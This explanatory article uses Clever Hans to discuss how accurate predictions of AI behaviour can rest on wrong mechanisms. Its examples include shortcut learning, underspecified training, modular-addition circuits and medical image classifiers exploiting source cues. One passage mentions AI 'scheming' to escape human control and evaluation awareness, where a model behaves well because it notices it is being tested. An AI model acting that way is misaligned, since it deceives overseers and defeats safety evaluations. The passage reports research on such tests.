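# When accurate behavioral predictions of AI systems rest on the wrong mechanism

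## What does it mean to predict an AI system correctly but misdescribe how it works?

People who work with an AI system usually have some idea of how it works, which they use to predict what it will do. Their predictions can be right even if that idea is wrong, and the mistake may go unnoticed as long as the system keeps receiving the same kind of input. Researchers in machine learning, the field that builds programs by training them on examples, often illustrate this problem with the story of a horse.

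### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse in Berlin whose owner, a retired mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had spent four years teaching him with elementary school methods. Von Osten showed him to visitors for free. They asked questions in German, and Hans tapped out the answers with his forefoot. When asked to add two fifths and one half, he tapped nine times and then ten, for nine tenths. He also gave the factors of 28 and the date of the coming Friday, and spelled words using a numbered table of letters. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. In September 1904, thirteen men, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, watched him and found no trick. They took no position on whether he could think, though many people read their report as saying that he could.

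Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) describes the experiments he and Stumpf ran that autumn, in which Pfungst varied what the questioner knew. In one series he showed Hans cards with numerals that nobody else present could see. He mixed these trials with others in which the questioner had seen the card, so that tiredness or a bad mood could not explain a difference between the two. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total.

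| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when nobody present knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

He also varied what the horse could see. With large blinders on, Hans could hear the questioner beside him but had to strain to see him. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he saw the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly did not. In another 11 trials, the experimenters could not tell whether he had. An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had left more than a third of the trials in doubt, and anyone who counted those as trials without sight would have concluded that Hans did not need to see the questioner.

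The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, their heads jerked up slightly, and he stopped. They made these movements without knowing it. Pfungst then made them on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4, held still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this sort gave the same result. Lowering the head was enough to start the tapping in 29 trials out of 30. Leaning further forward made Hans tap faster, which explained why he hurried through large numbers, a habit visitors had taken for a sign of intelligence.

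### The terms

An *observer's model* is what a person believes about how a system works and uses to predict what it will do. Von Osten's model, for example, was that Hans understood the question and calculated the answer. The *mechanism* is the process inside the system that turns inputs into outputs, described at a stated level of detail. An observer's model has *predictive adequacy* on a range of inputs if it accurately predicts the system's outputs for those inputs. It has *mechanistic correctness* if it correctly describes the mechanism.

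Von Osten's belief that Hans could calculate predicted the horse's behavior very well, since Hans nearly always gave the right answer. His more detailed theory did better still. He thought Hans could hear a question that the questioner only spoke inwardly, so blocking the sound should make him fail. Von Osten ran 20 trials with the sound supposedly blocked, and 95% of the answers were wrong. In 28 trials without the block, every answer was right. The theory had predicted 47 results out of 48. When Pfungst repeated the trials, Hans gave some right answers with the sound blocked, and he did just as well when the questioner did not even think the question. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion, since von Osten was unknowingly giving Hans the signal to stop tapping. In the failed trials Hans always tapped too many times, which fits this explanation, because he would have kept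 tapping if von Osten expected him to fail and never gave the signal.

Inputs are *in-distribution* when they come from the same source as the data used to train or first test the system. For Hans, that meant questions from a visible person who knew the answer. A *distribution shift* is a change in the kind of inputs a system receives, and the inputs after the change are *out-of-distribution*. Hidden cards and large blinders each caused such a shift. A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the usual inputs because a cue happens to accompany the right answer, and fails when the cue no longer does. Hans's rule was to tap until the questioner's head went up. A *confounder* is a property that varies together with the one an observer wants to measure, so the observer can mistake one for the other. Visitors wanted to measure what Hans knew, but the questioner in the courtyard nearly always knew the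 answer too. Confounders can also affect the controls. In 14 trials with calendar dates, Hans got four right although the questioner did not know the answers, but his groom was standing by and had worked out those four.

A *discriminating input* is one on which two candidate mechanisms would give different outputs. The hidden cards no longer met this definition once von Osten's circle added to their account that Hans noticed when a questioner did not know the answer, lost respect for him and played tricks. Their account then predicted failure on the hidden cards, just as Pfungst's did. But it did not explain why deliberate head movements could make Hans tap 14 for 3 plus 4 when the questioner knew the answer was 7, so those movements are better evidence than the more famous hidden-card test. They still changed only what Hans saw. With an AI model, researchers can also make an *intervention*,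 a deliberate change to the model's internal state, to see how the output responds.

Many AI tools detect things by giving each case a score, and researchers often rate these detectors by their *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means every positive case ranks below every negative one. Pfungst printed ten sample trials in which von Osten asked Hans the questions. Suppose an observer tries to detect Hans's last tap in these trials with the rule "he stops when the count reaches the number on the card". In the five trials in which von Osten knew the number, the rule flags every last tap and no other, so its AUROC is 1. In the five in which he did not, Hans tapped 14 for an 8, 8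 for a 4, 9 for a 7, 17 for a 10 and 9 for a 3. Here the same rule misses all five last taps and wrongly flags five of the 52 taps before them, so its AUROC is about 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

### A shortcut in the system, a mistake in the observer

In machine learning, "Clever Hans effect" normally refers to a fault in the system. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of medical speech recordings, defines it as strong performance that a model achieves by exploiting features unrelated to the task. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the same problem under the name of spurious correlations, which are links between incidental features and the right label that tend to change when real-world data shift. Neither definition includes people's beliefs about the model, but Hans became famous because of what people believed about him. Such a mistaken belief is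 a separate error, which can occur whether or not the model uses a shortcut.

A second horse, a mare called Rosa, also relied on a shortcut, but her exhibitor understood how it worked. While Hans was performing in his courtyard, Rosa was appearing in a Berlin variety theater with a similar act. Her exhibitor stood bolt upright while she tapped and bent forward when he wanted her to stop, so she did not need to understand arithmetic. Stumpf, who wrote the introduction to Pfungst's book, happened to sit at the side and saw the movement every time. The spectators in front could not see it and had the wrong model of how she answered. The exhibitor knew which cue she used and could have said in advance when she would fail.

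The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn describes the reverse case in *What is Cognitive Science?*. He imagines a sealed box that sends out electrical blips. A double blip usually comes just before a single one, and the order reverses only after a certain longer pattern. After watching for a long time, an observer could write a program that reproduced all this, and might well conclude that the wiring puts doubles before singles. In fact, the box transmits English words in Morse code. One blip is *e*, two are *i*, the longer pattern is *c*, and the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sent German or French instead, the pattern would vanish with no change to the wiring. That distribution shift would show that the observer's account was wrong, even though the box itself had no flaw and used no shortcut.

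The two errors also need different fixes. Removing a shortcut requires changing the system or its training data, but correcting a misdescription leaves the system unchanged. Someone who knows about the shortcut may still find the system useful wherever the cue is reliable.

### Correct at which level of detail

Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence makes "the right mechanism" more precise. A theory is *weakly equivalent* to the thing it models if it accounts only for the inputs and outputs seen in the laboratory. It is *strongly equivalent* if it also gives the algorithm or program that produces the outputs from the inputs. In his example, computers add in binary, while a pupil with pencil and paper reaches the same totals by a different method. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) states stricter conditions, under which weakly equivalent systems compute the same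 input–output function, and strongly equivalent ones also share the algorithm and the functional architecture, meaning the basic operations available to them and the way they store information. The paper classes the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human, as a test of weak equivalence only.

The stricter wording separates two situations that are easy to confuse. The computer and the pupil give the same answer to every sum, so someone who wrongly thought that the machine carried digits from column to column could not discover the mistake by checking more answers, though they might by comparing how long each takes. Hans and a horse that could really calculate would give the same answers only when Hans could see a questioner who knew the answer, so they were not even weakly equivalent over all possible questions.

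The same distinction is at issue in a current dispute over Centaur, a language model (a program trained to predict text). Its makers trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments containing more than ten million human decisions. It predicts people's choices across many kinds of experiment, and its makers present it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call this step an "ascription fallacy", in which an observer sees human-level behavior and credits the machine with a human-like process. They argue that because training rewarded Centaur for agreeing with human choices, one should expect agreement whatever process produces it. They also tested other language models on a standard experiment about learning from reward. These models had no special training for the experiment and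 received only a description of its structure, yet they fitted human choices about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

Centaur's makers also cite evidence that its internal activity resembled human brain recordings more closely after training. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this resemblance is a correlation, which could arise because people and the model worked through the same tasks. Their results weaken the inference that Centaur works like a human mind because it fits human behavior, since other systems achieve a similar fit. The results do not show what process Centaur uses, and Centaur could still share some steps with human reasoning.

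Any such claim also needs a level of description. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, complained that his field described the behavior of cells and of subjects without explaining it, and he proposed three levels of explanation: what a system computes and why, by what algorithm, and in what physical material. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, stresses that different algorithms can achieve the same goal. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose using Marr's levels to study language models. For Hans, "he taps until the head goes up" describes the algorithm, and it can be correct without describing the nerves in his legs.

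*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that no single level of description is the true one. It defines a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organized to produce some phenomenon, and holds that the best way to divide a neural network into parts depends on what the researcher wants to understand or control. Being free to choose a level doesn't make every description correct, however. Descriptions at different levels can both be true, but two descriptions at the same level can't be if they imply different outputs for the same input. "Hans calculates" and "Hans watches the questioner's head" conflict in this way. An observer who retreats from "Hans calculates" to "Hans gives the right answers here" is no longer making a claim about the algorithm.

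### Where the error enters AI research

The mistake gets in at three points: the description of a classifier, the label on a probe and the name of a test.

People tend to describe a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, by the job they built it for. *All I Hear is Noise* cites a case from the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Liu and colleagues reached nearly 100% accuracy on a widely used collection of recordings using only the silent stretches. This is a *partial-input baseline*, a test of how well a task can be done with an essential part of the input removed. The result suggests that recording conditions or properties of the audio channel served as a cue. A high score on these recordings is therefore not enough to show that a classifier detects dementia in speech. A classifier trained on whole recordings may still use the speech, but it could score well without it.

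A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an output. They name the probe after that property. Williams and colleagues note that "feature" sometimes refers to a component inside the model and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive tone. A probe can read a component reliably even if the probe's name misdescribes what the component represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a related tool to Hans. The tool describes a model's internal activity in words and checks the description by trying to reconstruct the activity from it. A successful reconstruction, like Hans's right answers, confirms the result but doesn't show how it came about.

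A test's name can also misdescribe what the test measures. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named for, and von Osten's arithmetic problems had very little of it, since they measured how closely a horse watched people. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) raises the same concern about tests for "scheming", in which an AI system would use deception to escape human control. It compares these tests with early research on language in apes and warns that researchers who fear scheming may be prone to read it into ambiguous results. The paper argues that the methods in use at the time gave limited support to claims that AI systems can scheme or tend to, though it does not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future systems. Results can also be biased in the other direction if a model behaves well because it recognizes that it is being tested,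 which is called *evaluation awareness*. A test named for safe behavior would then partly measure whether the model had noticed the test.

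## Why can different mechanisms give the same test results?

Ordinary tests use in-distribution inputs, on which two quite different mechanisms may agree almost always, or always.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose two rules disagree on a share *e* of the usual inputs. The chance that *n* independently drawn inputs include no disagreement is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If the rules disagree on one input in a thousand, 1,000 tests have a 37% chance of missing every disagreement. A tester needs roughly 3/*e* tests, or about 3,000 in this case, for a 95% chance of seeing one. If the rules agree on all the usual inputs, *e* is 0 and no number of tests on those inputs can distinguish them.

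Even 3,000 tests would produce only three disagreements on average. An observer whose account of the system fits the other 2,997 results could easily dismiss those three as noise.

A single input on which two rules predict different outputs is better evidence of which one a system follows than many inputs on which they agree. If both rules are deterministic, meaning that each always gives the same output for the same input, the system's answer fits one and rules out the other. Statisticians measure such evidence with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed output under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. An input on which both rules agree has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds between them. Ten thousand such inputs can rule out guessing, but they favor neither rule. If the rules are noisy and each gives the opposite of its usual answer to a yes-or-no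 question 10% of the time, an answer that fits only the first rule has a ratio of 0.9 to 0.1, or 9. Two such answers have a combined ratio of 81.

Cases that would expose a shortcut are often scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that the data developers use to choose and test a model often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data. If a cue fails to match the label in 1% of images, a set of 200 contains about two that could expose a classifier relying on it. They compared methods for correcting such classifiers and found that choosing between models became unreliable with so few of these images.

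### A hundred training runs with nearly the same score

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies learned from the same set of examples, called MNLI, and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. Both depend on the random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices.

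On 9,815 new MNLI examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. An observer could reasonably have concluded that training had produced much the same model each time.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose three rules of thumb that a model could pick up from MNLI. For each rule, HANS has pairs where the rule gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one. Random guessing would score 50%.

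| Rule: the second sentence follows if... | Pair on which the rule fails | Accuracy where the rule works | Accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| all its words appear in the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 93–98% | 5–55% |
| it is an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 98–100% | 1–14% |
| it is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 96–100% | 3–24% |

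Some of the widest differences between copies were on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The worst copy wrongly accepted every such inference, and the best rejected about two thirds of them. However, no copy scored above 4% on passive sentences like the one in the first row, so even the best were using something close to word overlap there, not grammar. Any two copies also disagreed on about 7% of the MNLI examples, but a single accuracy figure does not show which examples a copy got wrong.

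*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who sorted the same 100 copies by their weights. The copies that did well on the word-overlap pairs and those that failed lay in separate "basins", regions of low error separated by higher error. This supports the view that the two groups work differently inside.

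*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) later found an even sharper split among small language models trained from scratch to turn statements into questions. Take "The boy who can swim has left". English grammar moves "has" to the front, while a rule based on word order might move "can", because it comes first. On one mix of training data, most six-layer models scored 100% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, and some scored 0%. An average over seeds would have described almost none of them. Three-layer models trained on the same mix clustered around 70%.

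Researchers can now study such differences in general-purpose language models too. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new training runs of the Pythia models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used the smallest size to study how models identify which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. Performance improved similarly across seeds, but the attention heads most involved (components that pass information between words) were in different layers. Whether these count as different mechanisms depends on the level of description, since the same algorithm could run in different layers.

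Larger models may also agree more in their outputs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the word predictions of models trained from different random seeds drift apart partway through training and later move closer again only in the larger models. Such agreement makes it safer to predict one run's outputs from another's, but leaves fewer inputs that could reveal a difference in mechanism.

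### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which a misleading cue is so useful on the training data that the best-scoring model has to use it. A structural failure should produce the same defect in every run. When a procedure is underspecified, a sound model may score as well as an unsound one, and which one results depends on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed. The HANS results resemble both patterns, since every copy failed on passives but the copies varied widely on swapped subjects and objects.

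The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and *D*, the number of days they remain infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so only that difference can be inferred from the case counts. The rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and with β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Yet about 30% of the population is ill at the peak of the first epidemic, and less than 5% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated data from such a model and fitted the two unknowns to the early part. The answer depended on where the fitting procedure started, and two fits that matched the early data identically could predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. Epidemiologists get around this by using other evidence, such as patient data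 on how long the infection lasts.

The same thing happened with full-sized networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with different seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the altered ones. Other changes had less effect, and the standard deviation for altered brightness was only 0.3 points. Copies of a larger classifier, first trained on a much bigger image collection, scored higher throughout but still varied far more on some altered images than on ordinary ones.

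They also trained ten copies of a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. They compared two of the copies for calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match the actual frequency of disease. Calibration was nearly identical on the four types of camera in the training data but clearly different on a fifth. Results like these show that the copies differ internally, but not which cues each one uses.

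### Two ways to add on a clock

A new camera or a swapped subject can reveal a difference between the models above, but two different mechanisms can also give the same answer to every possible question.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that add modulo 59, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 58 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 59. Clocks work the same way with 12, so 3 hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. An observer could check the networks' answers to all 3,481 possible questions.

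Nanda and colleagues had earlier described a method for this in similar networks, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It places the numbers around a circle, adds the two angles and reads the sum from the resulting angle. Zhong and colleagues also describe the Pizza, which uses the midpoint between the two positions instead. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on the same line through the center as the midpoint of 8 and 5, and both pairs add up to 1. Each answer has its own line, so a network can find the sum from the line the midpoint falls on.

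Both methods give each candidate answer *c* a score and choose the highest. For two numbers *a* and *b*, the scores are:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* sets how far apart neighboring numbers sit on the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza formula does not contain *c*, so it scales all the candidates' scores equally and the same candidate still scores highest. The factor is small when *a* and *b* are almost opposite each other, which puts their midpoint close to the center. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite and the factor never reaches zero. Trained networks combine several circles with different spacings, which compensates for pairs that have a small factor on one circle.

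Checking the answers can't distinguish these two formulas, so Zhong and colleagues examined the scores behind the answers and intervened on the networks. In one network, the score of the right answer depended strongly on *a* − *b*, as the Pizza formula predicts. In another, which had a different attention mechanism, the score depended much less on *a* − *b*. When they kept only three of the circles, the first network's accuracy fell to 91.4%, while the second's stayed at 100%. They concluded that the first network used the Pizza formula and the second used the Clock formula.

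Two papers from 2025 dispute that conclusion. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of one more abstract method. This method combines several rough groupings of the numbers to narrow down the answer, much as one can identify a number from its remainders after several different divisions. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further and argue that the Clock does not occur naturally. They downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and found that first-layer activity in the supposed Clock formed the same flat disc as in the Pizza. The two designs were also almost indistinguishable by this kind of measure in hundreds of newly trained networks.

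If they are right, people who called the second network a Clock could predict all 3,481 of its answers from a wrong account of its mechanism. But the two original networks responded differently when Zhong and colleagues removed circles, so a description that covered those responses would still have to differ between the two networks. The formulas give the same answers regardless of which ones the networks use.

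### Why training often settles on a shortcut

When several rules fit the training data, training often favors a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) traces this first to how developers set the task. To teach a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, for example, developers give it labeled photographs. Most of the waterbirds have water behind them, and the labels don't indicate that the network should use the bird rather than the background.

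One reason a network may rely on the background is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to find simple rules before complex ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 demonstration by Shah and colleagues. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label. The trained networks used only the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. The 2026 paper examines the strongest components of what the networks learned on this task, and reports that they also pick up the photograph. The 2020 result therefore describes what determined the networks' answers, and they may have learned more than that.

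Besides simplicity, how easily a network can extract a cue affects whether it relies on that cue. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this the cue's *availability* and distinguish it from *predictivity*, which is how reliably the cue indicates the label. They built artificial data in which one cue gave the right label 90% of the time and another did so less often but had a much stronger signal. Networks relied on the stronger signal more than an ideal classifier would, and if it was strong enough, they preferred it to the more reliable cue. The effect grew with the number of layers and was weak in purely linear models. In a version with pictures, a network favored the color of a large circle over that of a smaller square, even though the square's color predicted the label more reliably. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than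 the object does, which may be why classifiers often use them.

More recently, *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts when a network will switch from one cue to another by treating learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description includes the rule itself and the bits needed to correct the rule's predictions on each example. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to state and 0.5 bits per example to correct, while a better rule takes 1,100 bits to state and 0.1 bits per example to correct. The shortcut gives the shorter description until there are 2,500 examples, after which the better rule does.

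Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits that networks had to classify as below or above 5. In one experiment, training on more data made the networks switch from relying on the digit's color, a shortcut, to relying on its shape. In another, more data made them switch from shape to a set of complicated watermarks that predicted the label better, but only in familiar settings. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. More data can therefore make a network more or less robust, and an account of its mechanism that is correct at one training size may be wrong at another. The researchers could separate the cues cleanly in these experiments, which they note is rarely possible with real data.

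Variety in the training data also affects which mechanism a model learns. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on sequences governed by abstract rules, in which particular symbols tended to fill particular roles, and then tested them with the roles reversed. When symbols always kept the same roles in training, models with a vocabulary of 100 symbols failed the reversed test. Models trained with larger vocabularies passed, and interventions on their internal states also indicated that they had learned the rule.

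### Rivals nobody has thought of

The reversed test worked because the researchers knew which two mechanisms they wanted to separate. HANS also targets specific mechanisms, three rules of thumb that its designers had in mind. A model that followed some other faulty rule would still pass if that rule gave the right answer on every pair in HANS. A likelihood ratio has the same limit, since it compares only the hypotheses that someone has put forward. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. He argues that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of when the evidence equally supported another that nobody had yet thought of.

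Researchers studying modular addition have already run into this problem. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues added the Pizza method to the list of known methods. Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks which receive the two numbers side by side arrange them on a doughnut-shaped surface, a possibility they say was missing from the earlier literature.

Retraining a model can reveal some rival mechanisms that researchers have not listed in advance. A researcher can train several copies with different seeds, as D'Amour and colleagues did, and look for inputs on which they disagree. Each such input distinguishes two mechanisms, even if nobody can yet describe either one. But this method finds only the mechanisms that those runs happen to produce, and it misses any error that all the copies share. On the passive sentences in HANS, all 100 copies of BERT gave nearly the same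 wrong answers, so comparing them would not have exposed the mistake.

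## Which image classifiers scored well by using the wrong cues?

If a misleading cue appears throughout the training data, every copy of a classifier may learn it. In several well-documented cases, the cue was a visible mark that the developers had overlooked in the images.

### The horse and the source tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs for comparing programs that recognize objects. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers that scored very well on its horse photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarizes the small patterns in an image as a list of numbers. Judging by the scores alone, both seemed able to recognize a horse.

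To find out which parts of a photograph each classifier used, the researchers made *relevance heatmaps* with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the classifier's score for "horse" and works backward, dividing each unit's share of the score among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit has 6 points and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. Every pixel ends up with a share, and the shares add up to the original score.

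The neural network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest on a small tag in the lower left corner that gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the correlation. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, but the network's score barely changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from car to horse. These edited photographs are better evidence than the heatmap that prompted them because they are discriminating inputs.

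Looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts them into groups. Delzer and Bender describe the steps:

1. Make a heatmap for every image of interest, usually at reduced size.
2. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbors. The strength of a link can be exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance between two heatmaps and σ sets how fast the strength falls with distance.
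3. Put the link strengths in a matrix *S* and compute *L* = *I* − *D*⁻¹*S*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *D* holds each heatmap's total link strength. The eigenvectors of *L* with the smallest eigenvalues give each heatmap a few coordinates, which place strongly linked heatmaps close together.
4. Divide the heatmaps into groups by these coordinates.
5. Have a person look at each group and work out what its heatmaps have in common.

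For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy separated four ways of recognizing a horse. One used the horse and rider, one used hurdles and other riding equipment, and two used the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. SpRAy also showed that the neural network used padding as a sign of an airplane. The developers had padded the edges of photographs to make them square, and on pictures of airplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. The network's output changed a great deal when the researchers padded the images differently. They had missed this problem when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object by hand. Because the network relied on the horse itself in horse photographs, an observer who studied only those could have wrongly concluded that it also relied on the object itself in airplane photographs.

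### Pneumonia or the hospital

The developers of CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, described its performance as radiologist-level. They had tested it on new X-rays from the same source as its training data, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the network and tested it across hospitals, using 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's network. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% at the other two.

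A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Much of the higher score came from telling the two hospitals apart. The network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, so about 73% of the pairs compared in computing AUROC match a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861.

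A second network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own. The pneumonia network might not have used the hospital as a cue, so Zech and colleagues tested that separately. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only how those cases were split between the hospitals varied.

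| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at these two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. When the rates were unequal, its score at the training hospitals rose, and the gap between that score and its Indiana score was statistically significant in all four cases. The Indiana data included only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the scores there are too imprecise to rank the five training sets.

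Using X-rays from only one hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

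Another cue is whether the X-ray beam entered the patient from the front or the back, which technicians often choose according to how ill the patient is. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a classifier to ignore this direction, and it did better than a standard classifier on X-rays from other hospitals.

### COVID-19 or the source of the X-ray

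Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that accurately detected the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way. They took X-rays of infected patients from an online collection of 408 images, many of them cropped from scientific publications, and took the other X-rays from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. Janizek called this "worst-case confounding" in an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) and explained that it lets a system learn to recognize the datasets instead of the disease.

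The networks scored highly on new X-rays from the same two sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Valencia images, expecting less confounding because both groups of patients came from the same region. These networks also scored highly on data from the source they were trained on and poorly on the first dataset. Simpler networks had the same problem. So did networks tested only against cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labeling is unlikely to explain it. The team audited hundreds of networks to allow for randomness in training, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

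Heatmaps were sometimes bright over the lungs, but also over the markers that show left and right, which differed in style between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between an X-ray from an infected patient and one from an uninfected patient. The network's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the infected patient's X-ray and rose by 13.85 for the uninfected patient's, an increase that multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in the infected group, also raised the odds.

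DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut. Networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the beam at new hospitals too, so a classifier that used these cues might keep its accuracy there. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The networks lost half their performance in Valencia, which supports this conclusion, but the researchers did not measure how much of the rest depended on cues that also worked there.

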